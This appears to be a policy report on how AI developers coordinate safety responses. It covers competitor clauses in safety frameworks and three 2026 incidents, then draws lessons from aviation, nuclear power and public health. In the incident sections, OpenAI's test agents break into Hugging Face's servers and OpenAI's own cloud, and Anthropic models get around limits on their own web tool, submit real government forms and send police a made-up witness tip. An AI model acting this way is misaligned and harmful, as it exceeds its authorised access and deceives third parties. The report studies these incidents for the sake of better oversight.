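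The developers' justification is that one company's restraint may protect hardly anyone. If a criminal can get the same help from a rival's model, a company with a strict filter loses customers without hindering the criminal. Anthropic described the added risk from lowering its safeguards in such a case as "small". OpenAI argued that a rival's unsafe release would limit how far its own safeguards could reduce the danger. Williams and colleagues add that strict safeguards can put a company at a competitive disadvantage, a motive that none of the frameworks mentions.

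To rely on this argument, a developer has to make three judgements.

1. **The rival's model has reached the dangerous level.** Developers find this difficult even with their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections while still unsure whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a developer may have only press releases and test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or impossible to compare with its own. If it overestimates the rival's model, it may lower its safeguards when no equally dangerous model exists.
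2. **The rival's safeguards are weaker.** Companies keep some safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons, and a model's behaviour does not reveal everything its developer did before release. Two different techniques can also give equal protection. Developers seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring their own safeguards, let alone anyone else's.
3. **Lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same.** This depends on how the harm happens. For deliberate misuse, it holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both models together. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, it probably fails, because more people would be using a poorly protected model.

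The developers' argument applies least well to loss of control over a model. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping their developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might also make each other more dangerous.

If a developer is 80% sure of each of the three judgements, and the errors are independent, it should be only 51% sure that all three are correct. The errors may also share a bias, since a company under commercial pressure has reason to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitors'.

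Even perfect judgement might not prevent safeguards from eroding. Williams and colleagues describe a sudden form of this erosion, which they call a race to the bottom. Suppose five developers each block 90% of dangerous requests, and a sixth releases an equally capable model that blocks only 40%. If all five have a clause like OpenAI's, and each decides that the damage is already done, each can drop to 41%, less than half its earlier level, and still follow its policy because it remains more protective than the sixth.

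In the gradual form, each developer makes a change too small to count as meaningful. If six developers each raise the total risk by 5%, one after another, it ends up 34% higher. Williams and colleagues think this increase could go unnoticed, especially if nobody is tracking the total.

Mistakes about rivals can gradually erode safeguards even when each developer follows a rule of staying ahead of its competitor. Suppose two developers both block 80% of dangerous requests, but each underestimates the other's figure by 5 points and sets its own 1 point above that estimate. The first drops to 76%. The second estimates this at 71% and drops to 72%. Three more moves bring them to 60% and 64%, although neither meant to be the less careful of the two. Accurate information about safeguards would have stopped this at the first step. It would not stop the sudden form, because there the five developers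 are already right about the sixth.

These are predictions, and Williams and colleagues do not report any developer using its clause. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused for safety while others continued without strong protections, had not yet arisen. Developers also have reasons for restraint. A company that openly weakens its safeguards may lose public trust, and its earlier precautions would make it hard to argue in court that any later harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare such a company to one of several asbestos mines that exposed the same worker. Some courts would hold every mine liable, even though better protection at any single mine would not have saved the worker.

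The clauses have changed since they first appeared. Anthropic's began in 2023 as an exception for an "extreme emergency", to be used only in consultation with governments, and became broader in October 2024. The 2026 rewrite removed the clause, but Anthropic can still cite the risk from other companies' models as a reason to go ahead with its own. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve.

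OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, but it announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not remain. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept the provision on security levels.

A competitor clause is an unusually informative part of a safety policy for rivals because it describes how one developer would respond to another. A company that reads OpenAI's clause learns that if it cuts its own safeguards, OpenAI might cut some too. This could deter a company from cutting safeguards if it worries about the total risk, but encourage it to cut them if it mainly worries about losing customers to a safer product.

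### Announcements outside the policies

Developers also announce responses one at a time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed pretraining (the first major stage in building a language model) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

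The delay gives rivals a date and a minimum length, which is more than any of the policies offers. It is also a costly signal, though a modest one. But Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, so rivals cannot infer which event would prompt another delay. They also cannot tell how much the filters must improve before releases resume. The 14-day wait may be more useful for prediction because it applies to every new frontier model, if Anthropic keeps it after the experiment.

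Rivals could respond to the delay in opposite ways. It may reassure a developer that fears slowing down alone, but a developer that wants to overtake Anthropic now knows it has at least six weeks to gain ground. The direct effect on safety is probably small, since smaller-scale research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

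Moonshot, a Chinese developer, announced in October 2026 that it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor scored 33%. Other developers can learn from this roughly how much the method achieves, but not what score, if any, would have made Moonshot withhold the model.

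Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, less than two weeks later. Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot reliably withdraw it, so many of the responses in the American policies are no longer available. Publishing the weights also makes the first two judgements in a competitor clause easier, because rivals can test the model's abilities themselves and see how easily its safeguards can be removed. A developer looking for grounds to relax its own safeguards would therefore find better evidence in an open model than in a closed one, but it would still have to make the third judgement, about total risk.

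OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on such responses. Its post called for shared thresholds and for each developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. If several companies applied the same rules, each would know better what the others had to do, which is the knowledge that participants in an assurance problem lack. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would lie or how a developer would pass the check.

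### Deployers and regulators

Businesses that use these models have even less information than rival developers. The 2025 edition of the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which academic researchers score developers each year, gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, which may explain part of the drop. Developers disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how their models are used after release and the effects of that use.

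A deployer would care most about use and effects. For example, a hospital group that notices strange behaviour in its letter-processing system would want to know whether other customers have seen the same thing. However, the index scores only what companies publish, so it may miss information that a large customer gets under its contract. A high score also does not show that a company has disclosed when it would switch a model off, since the company may have been open mainly about how it built the model.

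A hospital group that read every policy in the table would still not know whether it would get an hour's notice before losing access. When an incident occurs, OpenAI, for example, will check whether it has a legal duty to report and whether any other "external outreach is advisable". Warning customers presumably counts as other outreach, which leaves the decision to OpenAI's judgement at the time.

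Regulators publish more about what companies should do than about what they would do themselves. The 2026 American guidance asks developers to write down their intended responses to defined scenarios, but it does not commit NIST, the NSA or CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) to publishing their own. The *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published in January 2025, is a partial exception. It describes how companies can voluntarily report security incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI, and lists actions that CISA may take with the information. Developers can learn from it what kinds of help are possible, but they can't count on any of them because the actions are optional. The playbook also covers only cybersecurity, so it would be of little use for a model that gave dangerous medical advice.

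Zhang, Kodama and colleagues compared developers' policies with China's emergency framework, which is a general plan. Such a plan can establish in advance which authority leads and who must report to it, but a developer cannot learn from it alone whether officials would want a faulty model switched off at once or kept running while hospitals found a replacement.

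## Three cases from 2026: who knew what, and when

Frontier safety policies describe what a developer intends to do about a danger, while three episodes from 2026 show what developers, governments and affected organisations did. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision) broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent forms to real government websites. In December, the two companies announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

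Three hand-picked cases cannot show how often such failures happen. The organisations involved wrote most of the record themselves, and incidents that a company did not detect or did not disclose leave no public record. The dates on which one organisation notified another are more reliable than the dates of internal discoveries, because the recipient can contradict them.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

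The main attack began on July 8 and peaked from July 11 to 13, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 700 agents took part. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had assigned them a cybersecurity test and did not know they were attacking another company.

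Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, connected several signals. Staff then closed the flaw that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, dates the detection to "earlier this week", so probably between July 13 and July 15. By July 16, the company had brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to unnamed law enforcement agencies. It advised users to replace their access tokens. It knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used or who was running it.

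OpenAI's own accounts differ on when it first contacted Hugging Face. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, OpenAI dated its first enquiry to July 16, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging* (Willison, 2026). Its written report three weeks later gave the date as July 17 and said OpenAI had asked, "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer", whether the breach had affected its data. The later date is probably right, since OpenAI had longer to check it, and a timeline drawn from a short talk can easily merge events on neighbouring days. Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention any contact with OpenAI.

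On Sunday, July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its systems. OpenAI linked the activity to its cybersecurity tests and began revoking credentials that the agents in those tests had obtained, some of which gave access to Hugging Face. On July 20, it asked Hugging Face to help cancel those. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because an intruder had used them. OpenAI then realised that its own agents were the intruder, and said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

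| Date in July | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 | Little or nothing until about the 13th | Nothing of the attack on Hugging Face |
| 13–15 | An intruder was in its systems | Still nothing |
| 16 | An AI system had broken in, but not whose | What Hugging Face had published |
| 16 or 17 | OpenAI was worried about its own data | No sign yet that its data or its agents had any part in it |
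| 19 | Nothing new | Its agents had broken into its own systems |
| 20 | The credentials OpenAI had found were the ones the intruder had used | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |

Twelve days after the main attack began, and nine days after the start of its peak, OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face worked for five to seven days without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI also knew about the breach for the last four of those days, and the two companies had been in contact for three or four days. OpenAI then spent about a day investigating the break-in to its own systems before telling Hugging Face anything about it.

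Earlier contact from OpenAI would have done little to protect Hugging Face's servers, because Hugging Face had removed the intruder before OpenAI had anything to tell it. Earlier contact might have spared Hugging Face and the police some days of looking for a criminal, and helped Hugging Face work out sooner what had happened to the copied data.

OpenAI had more to gain from the technical traces of the attack that Hugging Face had extracted from its records. On July 19, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, the agents began a further break-in that gave them administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. They could read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring. If Hugging Face had sent the traces to every large developer as soon as it had them, and OpenAI had searched its own logs for them, OpenAI might have stopped the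 agents before they got that far.

But Hugging Face had no particular reason to write to OpenAI. It could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model or one with public weights, and if the weights were public, no developer would have had logs to search. OpenAI had a clue from July 16, when Hugging Face wrote that the attacking system seemed to be built on software for security research. A developer with hundreds of agents working on a cybersecurity test could have checked them that day. This is easier to see in hindsight, but developers could agree on this kind of response in advance. If each had promised to check its own agents within a day of any unexplained AI attack, OpenAI might have made the connection by July 17.

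The best chance to prevent the breach came earlier, and only OpenAI could have taken it. On June 27, 11 days before the main attack began, a security tool flagged suspicious activity that responders traced to the agents. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. About a month before that, another internal team had seen agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI conceded in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hugging Face would probably not have learned of these signals through an information-sharing agreement, since OpenAI did not consider them serious enough to interrupt its own test. A written trigger for halting evaluations, such as any unauthorised internet access, might have prevented the breach.

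Other companies' precautions also hindered Hugging Face's response. It first tried to analyse the intruder's 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, but the requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that it could run on its own computers, and told the providers, which it did not name, what had happened. If it had known beforehand that the safeguards would block such requests in an emergency, it could have had a substitute ready. It now advises other defenders to prepare one.

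Details of what happened inside OpenAI took longer to emerge. On July 24 the company promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face* (2026). A day later Delangue said he had asked OpenAI to release the details so that others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Hugging Face published its own technical account on July 29. OpenAI published its account 36 days after accepting responsibility, on August 26, and left out the exact instructions given to the agents. Until then, developers running similar tests knew that something had gone badly wrong at OpenAI but did not know enough to be sure of avoiding the same mistakes.

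METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent analysis on the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Their analysis supports the account of what the agents did, but the account of the exchanges between the two companies from July 16 onwards relies on the companies' own statements.

### Anthropic's models on government websites

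Nine days after OpenAI accepted responsibility, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three such incidents.

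The search missed a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic found it only in August, after discovering more transcripts with internet access while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and reported on September 9 that it had found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

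Anthropic discovered a less serious group of cases in late September. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of action by Claude models: running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing restricted data, and getting around limits on their own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

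At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a form to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description in the area at the time. The model was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, open accounts, give personal data, buy anything or make destructive submissions, but had not forbidden it to send forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

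*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form but used the real form when the copy failed to load. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them.

Hoefer points out that there are several intervals to measure in such a case. How long a developer takes to notice an event has different causes from how long it then takes to tell anyone, and the Philadelphia police combined the two when they criticised a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip.

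| | Sent | Anthropic found it | Recipient heard | Time to detect | Time to notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | 72 days | 9 days |
| First visa form | May | Late September | October 8 | Four to five months | At least 8 days |
| Other 19 visa forms | August | Late September | October 8 | One to two months | At least 8 days |

Almost nine-tenths of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police passed before Anthropic found the tip. Even if Anthropic had called within 24 hours of finding it, the police would have heard 73 days after the tip. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery cannot shorten the delay before discovery, and it could even discourage a company from searching its records thoroughly. Better monitoring could shorten that delay, but it finds only what a company has thought to look for. The tip and all the visa forms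 already existed when Anthropic reported on its search of 481 million transcripts. That does not contradict its conclusion, because the search was for signs of break-ins and Anthropic considers the forms much less severe.

The nine days were more clearly within Anthropic's control. Anthropic may have used some of them to look for related cases so it could inform everyone at about the same time, but the police did not need to know about the visa forms to discard a false tip.

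The delay did no known harm in Philadelphia because the tip went to spam, for reasons the police did not explain, and never reached a detective. If it had got through, detectives could have kept spending time on it for weeks before anyone could warn them. The police had no easy way to discover that an AI model had written the tip, and Anthropic did not know that it had been sent, so neither could have asked the other about it.

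Anthropic's disclosure did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The White House's AI task force, however, wanted "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public", according to a statement published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force described the events as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems and said that all AI companies must report such incidents.

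Two of the names came out anyway. Philadelphia's police announced the false tip before Anthropic had published its report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), and a State Department official told Axios about the visa forms. Anthropic could control what its own report said, but not what recipients did with its warnings. A developer with a similar problem can now expect a forceful public reaction, which might persuade it to report at once or make its lawyers more cautious about what it writes down. Hoefer notes that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when.

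### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

Anthropic had a simpler decision to make in July, when its researchers used a Claude model to find new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected any system in use, so the company was able to publish both in detail in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

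Later discoveries did concern cryptography in use. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and each reported them to the US government. The companies described this in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), writing that they had reported "promptly" and had consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". They withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported them. The statement also leaves open whether either company knew about the other's discovery before the government did.

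The public heard in stages:

1. **November 30.** Anthropic published research on a theoretical quantum attack against the kind of mathematics that newer encryption uses. It was unrelated to the secret discoveries, but the timing caused confusion.
2. **December 2.** Three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" and urged operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers.
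3. **December 3.** Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and had nothing to do with Anthropic's published research.
4. **December 5.** Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the companies that had made the discoveries.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two American notices. The notices may have been meant for different readers. A weakness that only a well-equipped state could exploit might endanger military secrets without threatening anyone's bank account. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, took roughly this view. He expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security" and did not think criminals could use it (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat,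 separate from Anthropic research*, 2026).

Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms or say whether quantum computers were involved, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. The prime minister's office also endorsed the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). The British and American governments gave the public much the same message within a day, but neither had published any evidence for it.

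Most organisations that use the affected cryptography still knew very little. A bank could not tell which of its systems to replace first. The joint statement did not reveal whether the weaknesses extended to the elliptic-curve mathematics that Bitcoin relies on to prove ownership. Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 on December 5 and fell back by mid-afternoon.

The arrangement resembles the confidential channel in Ding's model, which depends on reaching enough defenders. In this case, only governments and the two companies are known to have had the details. Secrecy also gives defenders less time if others can make the same discovery. The two companies had made such discoveries separately within months, and they acknowledged in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

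### Why the cryptography announcement was easier to coordinate

| | Hugging Face breach | Forms on government websites | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Hugging Face found the breach, and OpenAI later found its source | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Time before the developer knew | 12 days from the start of the main attack, 9 from the start of its peak | 72 days for the tip, one to five months for the visa forms | No incident; discovery dates withheld |
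| Time before it told others | It made the discovery while talking to Hugging Face | 9 days for the tip, at least 8 for the visa forms | "Promptly", by the companies' account |
| Who heard first | Hugging Face | The police and the State Department, a day apart | The US government |
| When the public heard | July 16 of the breach, July 21 of its source | October 9 | December 2 of the weaknesses, December 5 of who had found them |
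| What the developers held back | The agents' exact instructions | Names of the organisations | Algorithms, methods and discovery dates |
| Response ready in advance | None shared between the companies | None shared with the recipients | A move to existing encryption standards |

The last row probably explains a good deal. Long before the discoveries, NIST had published post-quantum standards that do not share the weaknesses, and Britain had set a timetable for adopting such encryption. Officials did not have to design a remedy or persuade anyone it was the right one, so they could tell organisations to speed up an existing plan without revealing what was wrong. Hugging Face had published a fairly full description of its breach in July, but other companies had no plan to follow after reading it.

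Anthropic and OpenAI also had little to lose by disclosing the flaws. The flaws were in mathematics that neither company had invented, and nobody had suffered a breach. The announcements also advertised how capable the companies' unreleased models were. By contrast, OpenAI in July and Anthropic in October had to admit that they had failed to control their own systems.

Free-riding was also not much of a problem for the two companies. A company that replaces weak encryption gets much of the benefit itself, even if its competitors delay, and it does not have to withdraw a product that customers could then buy elsewhere. Both companies moved their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. They would have found it harder to promise to pause training for the same period, because each would have worried about what the other was doing.

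The small number of actors also helped. Two companies reported to one government, which already had a channel to Britain. The companies had also taken a joint public position in August, when they and more than 100 others signed an open letter calling for "collective action" against AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). An incident at a hospital or a small software firm would involve people who had never dealt with one another.

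Cryptographic claims can also be unusually easy to check. If an attack runs in a few hours, its discoverer can share the code so that anyone can confirm it recovers the secret keys, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary on the July findings. Subtler attacks, such as the one on AES, often need human experts to check them. Outsiders don't know which kind Anthropic and OpenAI found, so they cannot tell how much easy checking helped, though the NCSC was confident enough to call the discovery valid. A developer's claim that it has brought its agents under control is much harder for another organisation to test.

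Time may have mattered as much as any of this. No attack was under way, so the companies and officials could settle their wording, and any disagreements over it, in private. They have not disclosed how long this took. OpenAI had no such opportunity in July, because Hugging Face published its account before OpenAI knew of its own involvement.

Even with these advantages, the responses agreed more on direction than on timing. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate", and the two AI companies set their own deadline for the first half of 2027. The NCSC also called for urgent action, but within its existing timelines, which give British organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems. Whitehouse insisted that those dates "aren't optional". A British bank that exchanges data with an American one could follow its own government's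 advice and still be three years behind its partner.

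## How aviation, nuclear power, public health and cyber security share warnings and responses

Officials could respond quickly to the cryptographic weaknesses because they already had replacement standards and timetables. Aviation, nuclear power, public health and cyber security have had decades to make similar preparations. Organisations in all four fields pass on warnings about what has gone wrong, but they less often agree beforehand how each of them will respond.

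### Aviation: reports to an agency that cannot punish

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 struck a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. Such an event, which causes no harm but foreseeably could have, is called a near miss. United told its own pilots about it, but no system existed for telling other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

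The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set up a reporting programme in May 1975. It then asked NASA to design and run a new one, because NASA had no part in enforcement. The new programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can use it to report anything they think unsafe, including their own mistakes.

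The FAA helps to fund the system and gives reporters limited immunity. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists four conditions under which it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
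4. The pilot can prove having sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The fourth condition requires proof, which could have put the reporter's anonymity at risk. NASA therefore sends the pilot the top strip of the form, with the pilot's name and a date stamp, and destroys the original report after analysing it. The pilot can show the strip to the FAA as proof, but NASA no longer has a name to reveal. The FAA is also not allowed to ask NASA who was involved.

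Two analysts screen each report within five working days. If they see a hazard, they can send an anonymized alert to whoever has the authority to fix it. In 2023, one alert led Los Angeles airport to plan a larger painted "X" on pavement that crews could mistake for a taxiway. After another alert showed that pilots' and controllers' charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern, the FAA arranged a correction. NASA cannot order recipients to act on an alert.

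ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. The number of reports depends on how dangerous flying is, but also on how many people fly, how many know about the system and how much they want the immunity it offers, so the increase can't be used to measure how much the danger has changed. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but that drop doesn't show whether the average flight became safer.

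Suppose 200 pilots misread a confusing chart and five report it. An analyst can find the problem from one report, but cannot tell from all five whether ten pilots misread the chart or a thousand. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is therefore much better at revealing hazards than at measuring how common they are. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and fewer than 20% of them enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. To estimate rates, researchers need to survey a sample of pilots that includes those with nothing to report. NASA designed a separate survey to do this, but GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009) found that sampling problems complicated the analysis.

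The evidence that ASRS prevents accidents is mostly indirect, and NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many the system has prevented. ASRS has issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA credits it with considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from unnecessary conversation at critical stages of a flight.

Sharing warnings did not prevent the collision of an army helicopter and an airliner near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, which killed 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times since October 2021. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had access to this information,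 but restricted the helicopter route only after the crash.

### Nuclear power: rivals that inspect one another

The nuclear industry also had an early warning that did not reach the people who needed it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they recovered. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, recommended warning other plants of the same design, but the company did not send a clear warning in time. In March 1979, a similar sequence of events at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted part of the reactor's core.

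American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. The political scientist Joseph Rees explains their motive in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). An accident at any plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them, so each company had an interest in how carefully the others ran their reactors.

INPO sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams include staff from other utilities, who know what to look for and take ideas back to their own plants. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare with the rest. Poor ratings can raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer takes them into account. INPO also analyses incidents and sends every member recommendations for avoiding a repeat.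 Its inspectors later check whether plants have followed them, whereas NASA can only send alerts.

American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, while emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably helped. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and specialised operators later took over many plants, so these figures cannot show how much INPO contributed.

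Rees also describes a case in which pressure from other companies was not enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not fix the problems. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board much harder, and senior managers left. Private inspection seems to have worked best when a regulator that could close plants supported it.

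The nuclear industry uses the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale to communicate the severity of events to the public and other governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced it in 1990. It runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The scale helps people in different countries understand an event quickly, but it does not include guidance on how to respond.

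The disaster at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 showed that severity ratings can lag behind an accident and that governments can respond to the same accident differently. Japanese authorities first rated it 4 on the seven-level international scale, raised the rating to 5 a week after the tsunami, and reached 7 only after a month. Japan evacuated people within 20 kilometres of the plant, while the United States advised its citizens to stay 80 kilometres away.

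The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), belonged to an international association of operators that shared information and conducted inspections similar to INPO's. In 2008, TEPCO's calculations suggested that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the defences were designed for less than 6. Despite its membership, TEPCO did not give the regulator this figure until four days before the 2011 tsunami.

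After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC ordered American nuclear plants to prepare ways of cooling their reactors if an explosion or fire destroyed much of the site, and it told its Japanese counterpart about these measures. According to the Japanese parliament's 2012 investigation, the Japanese regulator did not pass them on to the country's operators. The investigators concluded that the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if it had done so and TEPCO had adopted the measures.

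TEPCO's failure hurt other nuclear operators, as Rees's argument would predict. Within days of the accident, Germany ordered its oldest reactors to shut down, and by May 2012 every reactor in Japan was out of operation. Before the accident, the other operators had not been able to make TEPCO improve.

### Public health: a duty to report and a penalty for doing so

The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries. Most have agreed to report a potential health emergency of international significance within 24 hours of determining that one exists, according to *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*. Reports go to the World Health Organization, which can share them with other governments on a secure website. By December 2011, the site carried 24 events that the United States had reported since the current regulations took effect in 2007,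 according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*. Half involved influenza, and the others included contaminated heparin (a blood-thinning drug) and an oil spill.

From 1951, long before the current regulations, countries had to report cholera, plague and yellow fever within 24 hours. Some did not report outbreaks because they feared losing trade and visitors, according to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*. WHO could not force them to.

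A country that reports an outbreak has no protection comparable to a pilot's immunity, and other countries may close their borders to its goods and citizens even when that does little to stop the disease. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) argues that countries conceal outbreaks because others cannot credibly promise not to overreact. Countries have good reason to doubt such promises, since more than 30% of governments went against WHO's travel recommendations during the West African Ebola epidemic, according to research cited in *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, and many imposed blanket travel bans at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

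A country's willingness to disclose what has gone wrong therefore depends on what it expects others to do about it. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, tested this with meningitis reports from 54 African countries. Two changes of policy had altered the consequences of reporting:

- **A penalty.** After an outbreak during the Hajj in 1987, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that cost $55. It reportedly paid most attention to travellers from countries where meningitis was common, so a country that reported cases could make the pilgrimage harder for its citizens.
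- **A reward.** After a large outbreak in 1996, WHO set up a group to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that could show that weekly cases in a district had passed an epidemic threshold.

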